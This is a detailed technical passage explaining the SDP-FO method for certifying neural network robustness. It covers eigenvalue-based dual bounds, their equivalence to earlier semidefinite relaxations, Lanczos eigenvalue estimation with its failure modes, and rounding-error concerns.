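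In the example, with λc = 1 and κ = (0, 0, 0), the matrix has rows (0, 1, −1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), and its eigenvalues are −1, 0 and 3. The repair adds 1 to each diagonal entry, and the bound is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5. With κ = (1, 1, 0), the smallest eigenvalue is already zero, and the bound falls to ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1, the true maximum.

| λc | κ | Smallest eigenvalue | Bound on z − x |
|---|---|---|---|
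| 0 | (2, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

For the best of these points, the general identity becomes

1 − (z − x) = ½(1 + x − z)² + ½z² + ½(1 − x²) + z(x − z).

The two squares come from the matrix, the term ½(1 − x²) comes from the bound on x, and the last term comes from the ReLU, which makes z(x − z) zero. All four terms are non-negative, so z − x ≤ 1.

The eigenvector can also identify the input that attains the maximum. For κ = 0, the eigenvector with eigenvalue −1 is (1, −1, 0). Read as the vector v, it gives x = −1 and z = 0, where z − x is largest. At κ = (1, 1, 0), the same vector has eigenvalue zero, and all four terms of the identity are zero. In larger problems, the eigenvector need not match any real input.

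The example also shows why κ is useful. Only the diagonal entries for the constant and for x needed to be raised, but the uniform shift also raised the entry for z, which loosened the bound by ½. With κ held at zero, the largest eigenvalue of M is √(2λc² + 2) − λc, which is smallest at λc = 1, where it equals 1. The shift applies to all three diagonal entries, so no choice of λc gives a bound below 1.5.

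This waste grows with the network, because every unit of negative eigenvalue adds ½(N + 1) to the bound. For the MNIST network with 1,134 activations, a smallest eigenvalue of −0.01 raises the bound by about 5.7. By comparison, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the images they could certify survived a PGD attack with an average margin of 4.5 between the right class and the closest wrong one. Even an eigenvalue this close to zero can therefore decide whether a proof succeeds, so much of the solver's work must go into adjusting κ and λ to keep the shift tiny.

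The pseudocode printed by Dathathri and colleagues omits the factor ½ that appears in front of the sum in their formula for f. The result is still an upper bound, since the entries of the repaired κ are non-negative, but it is looser than necessary. In the example, the best bound would be 2 instead of 1.

The pseudocode also subtracts the smallest eigenvalue itself, not just its negative part, and then sets any negative entries of κ to zero. This is sound and can tighten the bound. Take λc = 1 and κ = (2, 2, 1), where the smallest eigenvalue is 1. The formula for f leaves κ unchanged and gives 2.5. Subtracting the eigenvalue gives κ̂ = (1, 1, 0) and, with the factor ½ restored, the exact bound of 1. Raising a negative entry of κ̂ to zero only adds to the diagonal, so the matrix remains positive semidefinite.

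### Why the bound matches the 2018 relaxation

SDP-FO forms the Lagrangian and then relaxes the inner problem, whereas the 2018 relaxation first replaces products with matrix entries and keeps every constraint. Dathathri and colleagues show that the two have the same optimal value when they use the same constraints. The proof must account for two differences and then show that a maximum over matrices equals a minimum over multipliers.

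Rescaling gives an equivalent semidefinite program. It replaces v by Tv and P by TPTᵀ, where T is an invertible matrix whose first row is (1, 0, …, 0). The new matrix is still positive semidefinite with corner entry 1, and each linear constraint on P becomes an equivalent constraint on TPTᵀ.

The 2018 relaxation requires the corner entry P₁₁ to equal 1, while SDP-FO requires only P₁₁ ≤ 1. The maximum is the same either way, because the corner entry of M(λ) is zero, so raising P₁₁ to 1 leaves the objective unchanged, and increasing a diagonal entry keeps P positive semidefinite.

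Let S be the set of positive semidefinite matrices with a corner entry of 1 and no diagonal entry above 1. Write φ(P) and qⱼ(P) for the objective and the constraints as linear functions of P. The 2018 optimum p* is the largest φ(P) over all P in S with every qⱼ(P) ≤ 0. The SDP-FO optimum is the lowest value, over λ ≥ 0, of the maximum of φ(P) − Σλⱼqⱼ(P) over S. It cannot be below p*, because subtracting the constraint terms cannot lower the value at feasible matrices. To show that it cannot be above p* either, take any t > p*.

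- As P runs through S, the points (φ(P), q₁(P), …, q_m(P)) form a closed, bounded and convex set.
- No point of that set has a first coordinate of at least t and all the others at most zero, since p* would then be at least t.
- Two disjoint closed convex sets, one of them bounded, always have a hyperplane strictly between them. Here this means that there are numbers α ≥ 0 and λⱼ ≥ 0 such that αφ(P) − Σλⱼqⱼ(P) < αt for every P in S. The signs follow because the second set stretches without limit towards larger first coordinates and smaller other ones.
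- The number α is not zero. The clean image's own activations give a matrix in S with every qⱼ ≤ 0, and with α = 0 the inequality would say that a non-negative number is below zero.
- Dividing by α gives multipliers λⱼ/α for which the maximum over S is below t.

Since t can be arbitrarily close to p*, the two optima agree. SDP-FO therefore adds no relaxation gap, and any difference between its bound and p* is an optimisation gap.

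Dathathri and colleagues justify this step by saying that the problem is convex and strong duality holds. Convexity alone does not guarantee strong duality, because some semidefinite programs have different primal and dual optimal values. The usual extra condition is strict feasibility, which Ueda and colleagues found tends to fail for deep networks. The argument above needs only that S is bounded, which the intervals on the activations guarantee. Without strict feasibility there may be no finite optimal λ, so the "min" over λ and κ should technically be an "inf".

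With λ fixed, the inner problem over κ is strictly feasible because ½I has positive eigenvalues and diagonal entries below 1. An optimal κ therefore exists for every λ.

The eigenvalue shift also depends on the intervals, since adding to κᵢ loosens the dual bound by a limited amount only because xᵢ² is known to be at most 1. Deleting the hidden-layer bounds, the remedy that worked best for Ueda and colleagues, would therefore not transfer to SDP-FO without some other limit on the squares of the activations.

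The "same constraints" condition needs a qualification, because Raghunathan and colleagues write the product condition of the ReLU as an equality, z² = zy, and Dathathri and colleagues write it as an inequality, z(z − y) ≤ 0. These are equivalent for exact activations, but after the relaxation the inequality allows more matrices. In a network with one hidden layer, a linear φ and no bounds on the hidden units, the optimum is still the same, because one can raise the diagonal entry for z² until equality holds without changing anything else. In deeper networks, raising that entry may violate the bound inequality for z, so the inequality version could be looser. To match the 2018 relaxation exactly, a solver can let λc take either sign, which corresponds to an equality, and the proof still works if the equality is split into two inequalities.

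Raghunathan and colleagues impose bound inequalities on the input and on every hidden layer except the last. SDP-FO rescales all activations, so it also uses bounds on the last hidden layer, which can only tighten the result.

The interval bounds ℓ and u matter more than either of these. Dathathri and colleagues report that SDP-FO verifies 91.0% of test images on an adversarially trained MNIST network, compared with 82% for the 2018 interior-point result on the same network. No solver can prove more than the optimum of its relaxation allows, so SDP-FO could not beat an interior-point solver on the same images if the relaxations were identical. The two figures come from different test samples, but the main reason for the gap is that they use different intervals. SDP-FO verified 83.0% with interval arithmetic, as in 2018, and 91.2% with CROWN's tighter intervals. The equivalence holds when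 both programs start from the same ℓ and u.

### Earlier uses of the eigenvalue form

The technique of replacing a semidefinite condition with an eigenvalue is about two decades older than SDP-FO. Christoph Helmberg and Franz Rendl introduced their version in 2000, in *A Spectral Bundle Method for Semidefinite Programming*, because interior-point methods have difficulty exploiting sparse or structured matrices. They consider problems in which every feasible matrix has the same trace, the sum of its diagonal entries.

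The lecture notes *Spectral bundle method* (2018) set out the pair of problems from which the method starts. The primal maximises ⟨C, P⟩ subject to ⟨Aₖ, P⟩ = bₖ and P positive semidefinite, and the dual minimises bᵀy subject to ΣyₖAₖ − C being positive semidefinite. If every feasible P has trace a, adding that fact to the primal changes nothing. For a fixed y, the largest value of ⟨C − ΣyₖAₖ, P⟩ over positive semidefinite matrices of trace a is a times the largest eigenvalue of C − ΣyₖAₖ. The dual therefore becomes

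minimise bᵀy + a·λmax(C − ΣyₖAₖ) over all y,

with no matrix condition left.

In the verification problem the trace is not constant, but the limits on the diagonal entries keep it at most N + 1. With an upper limit in place of a fixed trace, the eigenvalue counts only when it is positive, since P can shrink to zero otherwise. The smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M is minus the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(κ), so f can be rewritten as

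f(λ, κ) = c(λ) + ½[Σᵢκᵢ + (N + 1)·λmax⁺(M(λ) − diag(κ))],

where λmax⁺ is the largest eigenvalue or zero, whichever is greater. This is the form that Helmberg and Rendl's argument gives when κ plays the role of y. The difference in the derivation is small, as Dathathri and colleagues themselves point out. They start from intervals on the activations, which imply a limit on the trace, instead of assuming a fixed trace.

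Optimisation researchers developed this form long before it was applied to neural networks. In *Smoothing technique and its applications in semidefinite optimization* (2004; journal version 2007), Nesterov analysed gradient methods for minimising the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that depends linearly on the variables. Helmberg's *SBmethod* software minimises the largest eigenvalue of an affine matrix function and supports sign constraints on the variables, so it accepts problems of the same form as SDP-FO's. In *The spectral bundle method with second-order information*, Helmberg, Overton and Rendl later studied whether curvature information improves that method.

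The first application to neural networks came from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, a paper that precedes their relaxation for deep networks. It covers networks with one hidden layer. If each pixel changes by at most ε, the margin of a wrong class grows by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) that its gradient takes inside the ball. The gradient depends on the input only through the slopes of the hidden units, which lie between 0 and 1. Letting the slopes vary freely in that range turns the bound into the maximum of a quadratic function over a box, much like the problem MAXCUT, which asks how to split the nodes of a graph so as to cut as many edges as possible. The authors relax it to

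maximise ⟨M, P⟩ over positive semidefinite P with no diagonal entry above 1,

and write the dual as the minimum over a vector κ of

D·λmax⁺(M − diag(κ)) + Σᵢmax(κᵢ, 0),

where D is the order of the matrix. For κ ≥ 0 this is exactly the bracket in the rewritten f, with D in place of N + 1. The matrix M, however, contains only the network's weights and no multipliers λ. It does not depend on the image either, so one solution serves the whole test set.

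Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used the dual to train networks. Any value of the dual variables κ gives a valid bound, so they minimised the training loss plus the bound over the weights and κ together. Each step required computing one top eigenvector per class pair instead of solving a semidefinite program. On MNIST they obtained a network with 4.2% error on clean images and a proof that no attack with ε = 0.1 could push the error above 35%.

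The bound was loose on networks trained in other ways, because it allows for gradients anywhere in the input space, not just near the image. On a network of the same size trained against the LP relaxation, the bound left 93% of test images without a proof, compared with 20% for the later relaxation. Even on the network trained to minimise the bound, the later relaxation lowered the certified error from 35% to 20%. The bound lacked the constraints with multipliers λ, which describe what the network does near a particular image.

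Dvijotham, a lead author of SDP-FO, had earlier tried a different way around the matrix condition for deep networks. *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same Lagrangian, keeps the box constraints on x in the inner maximisation, and requires H, the N × N matrix of second derivatives, to have no positive eigenvalue. The Lagrangian is then concave in x, so any tangent plane lies above it, and maximising that plane over the box gives an upper bound in closed form.

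In the one-ReLU example, setting λc = 1 and the multiplier on x² − 1 ≤ 0 to ½ makes −H the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which is positive semidefinite. The maximum of the Lagrangian over the box is then 1, the same bound that SDP-FO gives. In general, moving κ₁ to κ_N into the multipliers on the bound inequalities turns any feasible point of the SDP-FO dual into one that satisfies the condition on H, and convex duality on the box gives the reverse. The two problems therefore have the same optimum when they have the same constraints.

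The methods differ in how they handle the semidefinite condition. Dvijotham and colleagues first use auxiliary matrices to split the condition on H into one smaller condition for each pair of neighbouring layers, and prove that the smaller conditions are together equivalent to the original. Storing full auxiliary matrices would take memory that grows with the square of a layer's width, so they use only diagonal ones. They also replace each semidefinite condition with diagonal dominance, which requires every diagonal entry to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Diagonal dominance implies that a symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite, and a solver can check it without computing eigenvalues. Optimising over a rescaling of the rows and columns lets more matrices satisfy the requirement.

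Requiring diagonal dominance weakens the bound because it excludes some positive semidefinite matrices. The matrix −H in the example is diagonally dominant, since 1 ≥ 1 and 2 ≥ 1. But the 3 × 3 matrix of ones is positive semidefinite and not diagonally dominant, because each diagonal entry is 1 and the rest of its row adds up to 2. Rescaling doesn't help, because it would require three positive numbers each at least as large as the sum of the other two, which is impossible. Dvijotham and colleagues could handle networks two orders of magnitude larger than off-the-shelf SDP solvers could, but they solved a weakened relaxation. SDP-FO keeps the full relaxation but needs an eigenvalue computation at each step.

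Their paper also gives a condition under which the relaxation gap is zero. The condition applies to SDP-FO too when the constraints match, because the optimum is then the same. It assumes that the network is linear around the worst input. The margin of linearity measures how far each unit's input is from zero, the point at which the unit would switch, when the network is given that worst input. For a network with one hidden layer, the relaxation is exact if the gradient times this margin, both normalised by the size of the weights, is at least the perturbation radius times a measure of how non-concave the specification is. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes networks more linear around the data, so the condition is more likely to hold for robust networks. The condition is hard to check because it depends on the worst input, which the verifier does not know.

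One reviewer of the paper by Dathathri and colleagues questioned the novelty of SDP-FO, describing the eigenvalue proposition as just a Lagrangian reformulation of the 2018 relaxation. The reviewer also noted that the submission did not cite the existing literature on first-order methods for semidefinite programs. In their reply, Dathathri and colleagues agreed that the ideas behind the reformulation were not new and that it closely follows Helmberg and Rendl. They said they were not claiming a general-purpose SDP solver or a novel reformulation of the semidefinite approach to verification.

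They claimed instead to be the first to apply the eigenvalue form to neural network verification, and to show that automatic differentiation of ordinary network layers supplies everything the method needs, with memory and time per step that grow linearly. They added the practical measures that make the optimisation converge, along with proofs for networks that no earlier method could handle, and the reviewer raised the score.

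The claim to be first needs a qualification, because *Certified Defenses* had minimised an eigenvalue bound for networks with one hidden layer two years earlier, and all three of its authors also worked on SDP-FO. The claim holds for the 2018 relaxation of deep networks, where M depends on thousands of multipliers and changes with every image. M is then too large to build at each step, so the value of the reformulation depends on finding M's smallest eigenvalue using only matrix-vector products.

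## Finding the smallest eigenvalue without storing the matrix

SDP-FO needs the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix A = diag(κ) − M(λ) at every step. A has order n = N + 1, so it takes 400 MB in single precision for a network with 10,000 activations. A graphics processor can hold that much, but the multipliers change at every step, so the solver would have to rebuild the matrix thousands of times. Instead, SDP-FO computes products of A with vectors by running the network forwards and backwards, and passes them to the Lanczos method, which needs only these products to estimate extreme eigenvalues. The estimate is never below the true smallest eigenvalue, so the resulting bound can be too tight, and a proof also needs a reliable eigenvalue at the end.

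### Products from forward and backward passes

Write a vector v of length n as its first entry v₀ followed by a vector w of length N. The layout of M then gives

Av = κ ⊙ v − (gᵀw, v₀g + Hw),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the bracket lists the first entry and then the other N. Dathathri and colleagues print two versions of this formula in one line, and one of them has all its signs reversed. A solver that used that version would look for the smallest eigenvalue of −A, which is minus the largest eigenvalue of A.

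The vectors g and Hw are both derivatives of the Lagrangian L = c + gᵀx + ½xᵀHx. Its gradient with respect to x is g + Hx, which equals g at x = 0. Automatic differentiation, which machine-learning libraries use to compute gradients, evaluates this gradient with about as much computation as one forward pass and one backward pass.

The solver computes Hw by differentiating twice. The dot product of w with the gradient of L, wᵀg + wᵀHx, is a scalar function of x whose gradient is Hw. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that this Hessian-vector product takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward and backward pass. Because L is quadratic, subtracting its gradient at x = 0 from its gradient at x = w also gives Hw exactly. The vector g doesn't change while λ is fixed, so the solver can compute it once per search step. Each product with A then needs only one new Hessian-vector product.

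Writing out a single layer shows where the passes come from. Let z = ReLU(Wy + b), with multipliers λc on the constraints z ⊙ (z − Wy − b) ≤ 0, and let w_y and w_z be the parts of w that belong to y and z. Leaving out the rescaling of the activations, which only adds factors entry by entry, these constraints contribute

- λc ⊙ (Ww_y) − 2λc ⊙ w_z to the entries of Hw for z, and
- Wᵀ(λc ⊙ w_z) to the entries of Hw for y.

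The bound inequalities only add multiples of the entries of w, and the linear constraints affect only c and g. The layer therefore needs one multiplication by W, as in a forward pass, and one by Wᵀ, as in a backward pass. A processor can work on all the layers at once because their inputs are all parts of the known vector w, whereas in an ordinary forward pass each layer needs the previous layer's output first.

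Convolutional layers need no special treatment in SDP-FO. Dathathri and colleagues tested it on networks including CNN-A, whose first layer applies 16 filters of 4 × 4 pixels with a stride of two pixels. For a 28 × 28 greyscale image, this layer has 256 weights. If each filter is applied at 14 × 14 positions, the layer has 3,136 outputs, and the explicit matrix W has 2.5 million entries, almost all of them zero. An interior-point solver needs those entries, at least in sparse form, to set up its constraints. SDP-FO instead calls the library's convolution routine for W, and automatic differentiation supplies the matching routine for Wᵀ. According to jax_verify's *SDP Verification*, the documentation of the released code, the user supplies a function that evaluates the Lagrangian for any x, the intervals for the activations, and the shapes and signs of the multipliers. To change the architecture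 or the specification, the user changes that function.

### The Lanczos method

The smallest eigenvalue of A is the minimum of vᵀAv over all vectors v of length one. The Lanczos method minimizes the same quantity over the unit vectors in a small subspace that grows by one dimension per step. It starts from a random vector b, and after k steps the subspace, called the Krylov space, contains every linear combination of b, Ab, A²b, …, Aᵏ⁻¹b. Each new dimension requires one product with A.

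The Krylov space can contain a good approximation to the eigenvector the solver needs even when it has few dimensions. Every vector in the space has the form p(A)b, where p is a polynomial of degree at most k − 1. If b is written as a sum of eigenvectors of A, applying p(A) multiplies the component with eigenvalue μ by p(μ). A polynomial that is large at the smallest eigenvalue and small at the others therefore produces a vector close to the required eigenvector. Minimising vᵀAv over unit vectors v in the space selects the best such polynomial, and higher degrees allow sharper peaks. The older power method keeps only the last vector in the sequence, so it uses one fixed polynomial.

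The vectors b, Ab, A²b and so on soon become almost parallel, so the method replaces them with an orthonormal basis q₁, q₂, …, q_k. Urschel (2020), in *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method*, gives the recurrence. It begins with q₁ = b/‖b‖ and β₀ = 0, and step i does the following:

1. Compute v = Aqᵢ.
2. Set αᵢ = qᵢᵀv.
3. Replace v by v − αᵢqᵢ − βᵢ₋₁qᵢ₋₁.
4. Set βᵢ = ‖v‖ and qᵢ₊₁ = v/βᵢ.

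Subtracting multiples of qᵢ and qᵢ₋₁ is enough to make v perpendicular to all of q₁, …, qᵢ. For j < i − 1, Aqⱼ is a linear combination of q₁, …, qⱼ₊₁, all of which are perpendicular to qᵢ. Since A is symmetric, Aqᵢ is therefore already perpendicular to qⱼ.

Let Q be the matrix with columns q₁, …, q_k. Then T = QᵀAQ is tridiagonal, with αᵢ on its diagonal and βᵢ just above and below it. The smallest eigenvalue θ of T, called a Ritz value, is the minimum of vᵀAv over unit vectors v in the Krylov space. T has only k rows, so finding θ takes very little time. If y is the corresponding unit eigenvector of T, then Qy is the estimate of A's eigenvector that SDP-FO uses to compute its gradient.

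In the previous section's example, with λc = 1 and κ = 0, A has rows (0, 1, −1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Its smallest eigenvalue is −1. Starting from b = (1, 0, 0), the recurrence gives α₁ = 0, β₁ = √2, α₂ = 2, β₂ = 1 and α₃ = 0. With κ = 0 and c = 0, the bound computed from θ is −(3/2)θ.

| Steps | Ritz value θ | Bound on z − x computed from θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 − √3 ≈ −0.73 | 1.10 |
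| 3 | −1 | 1.5 |

### Memory

The recurrence uses only the two most recent basis vectors, so computing θ takes little more storage than a few vectors of length n. But computing the eigenvector Qy requires all k basis vectors. A program can either store them all or run the recurrence a second time, adding each vector to a sum weighted by the entries of y as it recomputes them.

Rounding errors are another reason to store the basis vectors. In floating-point arithmetic, the computed vectors gradually stop being perpendicular, and T can then have several copies of an eigenvalue that A has only once. The usual remedy is to subtract from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones, which takes work proportional to k²n. The basic algorithm in Tropp (2021), *Randomized block Krylov methods for approximating extreme eigenvalues*, does this twice at every step. The hessian_eigenthings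 library, which also finds extreme eigenvalues without storing the matrix, does it by default only for runs of up to 50 steps, according to its documentation page *top k eigenvalues*.

Dathathri and colleagues state that SDP-FO's memory use is proportional to Nk and report that Lanczos converged with k much smaller than N. With N = 10,000 and their k = 200, the Lanczos basis has two million entries and takes 8 MB in single precision. CNN-A's roughly 200,000 weights add less than 1 MB, and the passes through the network need a few more vectors of length N. An interior-point solver would need about 14 GB.

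### An estimate that errs on the unsafe side

A Ritz value is a minimum over a subspace, so it is never below the minimum over the whole space, which is the true smallest eigenvalue. If a run stops early, θ is too high, and adding −θ to the diagonal leaves A with a negative eigenvalue. The repaired multipliers are then not dual feasible, so the bound computed from them is not guaranteed to hold. In the example, one Lanczos step gives the bound z − x ≤ 0, which is false because z − x = 1 at x = −1. Two steps give z − x ≤ 1.10, which is true, but the calculation does not prove it.

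Each unit of negative eigenvalue should add ½(N + 1) to the bound. If the Ritz value is λmin + δ, and both it and λmin are negative, the computed bound is therefore too low by

½(N + 1)δ.

Dathathri and colleagues compared the two bounds on a CIFAR-10 classifier with roughly 10,000 activations. The Lanczos bound was lower than the bound from the true eigenvalue by 0.14 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. By the formula, this corresponds to δ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. They call this gap small compared with the average difference of 0.60 between the proven bound and the value found by a PGD attack. But it is almost a quarter of that difference, and a solver that used the Lanczos value would wrongly report an image as verified if its valid bound was 0.1.

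The printed algorithm returns the lowest bound found at any step, which makes the bias worse. If these bounds come from Lanczos, the lowest one is likely to come from a step where the estimate was especially far off. The gradient steps can also worsen the bias, since they may lower the estimated bound by moving to multipliers for which Lanczos converges more slowly, rather than by lowering the true bound.

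The result also depends on the start vector. In the example, the eigenvector for −1 is (1, −1, 0). If Lanczos starts from (1, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to it, every later Krylov vector is also perpendicular to it. The recurrence stops after two steps with β₂ = 0 and the exact eigenvalues 0 and 3. The run appears to have converged, but it has missed the smallest eigenvalue, −1.

*Perspectives on information-based complexity* states that no fixed start vector b can guarantee an approximation for every symmetric matrix of order n with fewer than n matrix-vector products. A random b is almost never exactly perpendicular to the eigenvector, but its component along the eigenvector can be very small. Lanczos may then settle near a different eigenvalue for many steps before it moves on. *On estimating the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm* (Parlett, Simon and Stringer, 1982) calls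 this misconvergence, and recommends its Lanczos-based algorithm especially for large matrices and low accuracy requirements. SDP-FO has large matrices, but its final bound needs high accuracy because of the factor ½(N + 1).

### One exact eigendecomposition at the end

The search can safely use unreliable eigenvalues, because only the point that the solver finally reports needs a reliable one. For that point, SDP-FO uses SciPy's symmetric eigenvalue routine, which works on the full matrix and doesn't depend on a start vector.

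On the CIFAR-10 classifier, 200 Lanczos steps took about 0.1 seconds and the full eigendecomposition took five minutes. For the decoder of the variational autoencoder, the times were about 0.2 seconds and two hours. With 10,000 search steps, the default in jax_verify, a full decomposition at every step would take five weeks for the classifier. The released code therefore uses Lanczos during the search, with 30 or 100 Lanczos steps depending on the solver function. By default, it evaluates the bound with a full decomposition every 1,000 search steps.

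The decoder appears to be larger than described. Dathathri and colleagues say it has about 10,000 activations, like the classifier, but its eigendecomposition takes two hours, 24 times as long as the classifier's. Because the time grows as the cube of the matrix order, this suggests a matrix almost three times as large. The listed layers are consistent with this. The last is a transposed convolution with stride 1 that outputs a 28 × 28 image, so the 32-channel layer before it is presumably also 28 × 28 and would contain 25,088 activations on its own.

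The final check needs the memory and time that the search avoids. The program must build all of A, for example by multiplying it with each column of the identity matrix, and then decompose it. At N = 10,000, A takes 0.8 GB in double precision, but at N = 100,000 it would take 80 GB, and the decomposition would run for about three and a half days. SDP-FO's memory use is therefore linear when it finds the multipliers but not when it certifies them. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that a single exact decomposition may be infeasible for even larger models, and they suggest using high-confidence error bounds for Lanczos instead.

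### Cheaper checks for larger networks

The residual is the easiest error measure to compute. For a Ritz value θ with unit vector u, it is r = Au − θu, and A always has an eigenvalue within ‖r‖ of θ. Lanczos gives ‖r‖ with almost no extra computation, as β_k times the absolute value of the last entry of y. But the eigenvalue near θ may not be the smallest. When Lanczos starts from (1, 1, 0) in the example, it returns θ = 0 with a residual of zero, although the smallest eigenvalue is −1. Turning a residual into a valid bound on λmin requires separate evidence that no other eigenvalue lies below θ. Without that evidence, a small residual only suggests that the run has converged.

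A factorisation test gives that evidence. It uses the Cholesky factorisation, the same triangular factorisation that interior-point solvers apply to their linear systems. In exact arithmetic, the algorithm runs to completion with a positive diagonal exactly when the matrix is positive definite. A verifier does not need to know λmin for this test. It can ask how large a shift s the specification can afford, which is the s that makes the bound c + ½Σ(κᵢ + s) equal to zero:

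s = −(2c + Σκᵢ)/(N + 1).

If s is positive and the factorisation of A + sI succeeds, then κ + s·**1** is feasible and the specification holds. One factorisation therefore shows whether the current multipliers prove the specification. In the example, the specification z − x ≤ 1.6 gives φ = z − x − 1.6 and c = −1.6. Then s = 3.2/3 ≈ 1.07, which lifts the eigenvalue −1 above zero. For z − x ≤ 1.4, s ≈ 0.93, which is too small, and the test fails.

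The factorisation takes about n³/3 operations. With n = 10,000 and 10¹¹ operations per second, it takes a few seconds, compared with five minutes for the eigendecomposition. It still needs the matrix in memory, but it can exploit the zeros in A, which links only neighbouring layers. Eliminating the activations layer by layer and the constant last creates no new entries between distant layers. For L layers of equal width, this takes about L/3 times less memory than storing half of the full matrix. The saving is much smaller for shallow convolutional networks. On MNIST images, the second convolution of CNN-A probably holds about 60% of the activations, and its block of the matrix fills in almost completely.

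Probabilistic bounds do not need the matrix at all. Kuczyński and Woźniakowski proved one in 1992 for Lanczos with a start vector drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. In the form that Urschel gives, and carried over to the smallest eigenvalue, the probability that

θ − λmin > ε(λmax − λmin)

is at most 1.648·√n·e^(−√ε(2k−1)). The bound holds for every symmetric matrix, whatever its eigenvalues.

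The classical convergence estimates depend on the gap between the extreme eigenvalue and its neighbour, and in verification this gap tends to vanish. If finite multipliers attain the optimum of the relaxation, then AP = 0 at the optimum for any optimal matrix P. When the relaxation gap is positive, P has rank at least two, because a rank-one P would correspond to real activations. A then has at least two zero eigenvalues at the optimum, and near the optimum they are separate but very close. Urschel gives an example with a small gap where the classical estimate is useless for any number of steps k, while the gap-free error bound keeps shrinking roughly as 1/k².

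The formula bounds the error relative to the whole spread of eigenvalues, λmax − λmin, and Urschel notes that the error relative to the smallest eigenvalue itself has no such limit. Dathathri and colleagues do not report the spread for their networks. If it is 1, n = 10,001, and the acceptable failure probability is one in a million, the formula guarantees an eigenvalue error of at most 0.0022 after 200 steps. An error that large would loosen the verification bound by about 11, which makes the guarantee useless, although the measured error in the verification bound was only 0.14. Guaranteeing 0.14 requires ε = 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ and about 1,800 steps. At the measured speed, these products would take about a second, plus the extra work of keeping the longer basis perpendicular. The number of steps grows with the square root of the spread, so for a spread above about 30 the formula requires more than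 n products, and the method loses its advantage.

The number of steps k also grows with the size of the network. To keep the error in the bound fixed, δ must shrink in proportion to 1/N, so k grows roughly as √N·ln N if the spread stays the same. The memory for the basis then grows a little faster than N^1.5. Much better guarantees of this general kind are not possible. Urschel cites lower bounds from other researchers, who construct random matrices for which k must be at least on the order of ln(n)/√ε.

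Starting from several vectors at once can reduce the number of steps. Tropp analyses this block version and proves that the failure probability falls exponentially with the number of vectors. For the same guarantee, his formula gives about 700 steps with eight vectors and 1,800 with one. Eight vectors need more matrix-vector products in total, but Tropp points out that on many computers multiplying a matrix by several vectors takes about as long as multiplying it by one. The larger basis takes about 450 MB in double precision, more than half of what the full matrix needs.

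Such a guarantee assumes that the start vector is independent of the matrix. If the search reused one start vector at every step, the final λ and κ would depend on it, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The final check therefore needs a fresh random vector, and the verifier must not rerun a failed check until it passes. The guarantee also has to cover all specifications together. With 500 images and nine specifications each, a failure probability of one in a million per check limits the chance of even one false proof to about 0.5%. This probability depends only on the verifier's own random numbers, so an attacker who chooses the input cannot influence it.

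### Rounding errors

The eigendecomposition that Dathathri and colleagues call exact does not use a Lanczos-type iterative approximation, but it still runs in floating-point arithmetic. Good routines return the eigenvalues of a matrix that differs very slightly from the input. In double precision, with entries of moderate size, the resulting error in the bound is usually far below 10⁻⁴. This error could change the verdict only for an image whose bound is almost exactly zero, but the computed result is not, strictly speaking, a proof.

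The factorisation test can close most of this gap, because its rounding errors have a known limit. If the floating-point factorisation of a matrix completes, the matrix is within about (n + 1)·u times its trace of a positive semidefinite matrix, where u is the relative rounding error of one operation, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. For n = 10,001 and an average diagonal entry of 1, this limit is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Adding that much to every entry of κ raises the bound by only 6 × 10⁻⁵ and makes the conclusion rigorous for the matrix in memory. In single precision, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the corresponding margin would raise the bound by about 30,000.

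The precision of the matrix entries matters too. *Numerical stability*, a guide to computing the eigenvalues of Hessian matrices, describes single precision as adequate for qualitative analysis but recommends double precision when the exact size of an eigenvalue matters, as it does for a verification bound. Single-precision entries of order ten could plausibly cause an error of 10⁻⁶ in the smallest eigenvalue, which would shift the bound by 0.005 when N = 10,000.

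Rounding also affects parts of the proof outside the eigenvalue calculation. The constant c(λ) is a sum of thousands of rounded terms, and the intervals ℓ and u are computed with rounding too. If rounding makes an interval slightly too narrow, the inequality x² ≤ 1 can fail for some allowed input. Interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards would remove both problems but give slightly looser bounds.

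Even a fully rigorous calculation would prove a statement only about the network computed in exact arithmetic. The deployed network rounds, often to single precision, and its output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Dathathri and colleagues count an image as verified when the bound is below zero, which leaves no margin for these effects. Requiring the bound to be below a small negative number such as −0.001 would probably lose very few proofs, and it would cover rounding in the deployed network as long as rounding changes the difference between two class scores by less than 0.001.

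## The optimisation loop and its convergence

At each step, SDP-FO runs Lanczos to approximate an eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of A = diag(κ) − M(λ). It uses this vector to estimate the current bound and to update the multipliers λ and κ with the same gradient-based optimisers used to train neural networks. It repeats this up to 150,000 times per specification.

### The algorithm step by step

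1. Compute an interval [ℓ, u] for every activation with interval arithmetic or CROWN, and rescale each activation to lie between −1 and 1.
2. Write a function that evaluates the Lagrangian L(x, λ) for the network and the specification.
3. Set λ = 0 and give κ a closed-form starting value (derived below).
4. Run Lanczos on A to get a unit vector v close to the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.
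5. Evaluate the bound with vᵀAv in place of the smallest eigenvalue, and store the multipliers if the bound is the lowest so far.
6. Differentiate the bound with respect to λ and κ, treating v as a constant.
7. Update λ and κ with a gradient-based rule, then set every negative entry to zero.
8. Go back to step 4 until the step limit, then recompute the best bound with a full eigendecomposition.

The core of this takes Dathathri and colleagues about 100 lines in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing with automatic differentiation.

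### The subgradient

The objective f is convex but has kinks, so it does not have a gradient everywhere. Danskin's theorem deals with this by writing the eigenvalue as a maximum:

−λmin(A) = max over unit vectors v of −vᵀAv.

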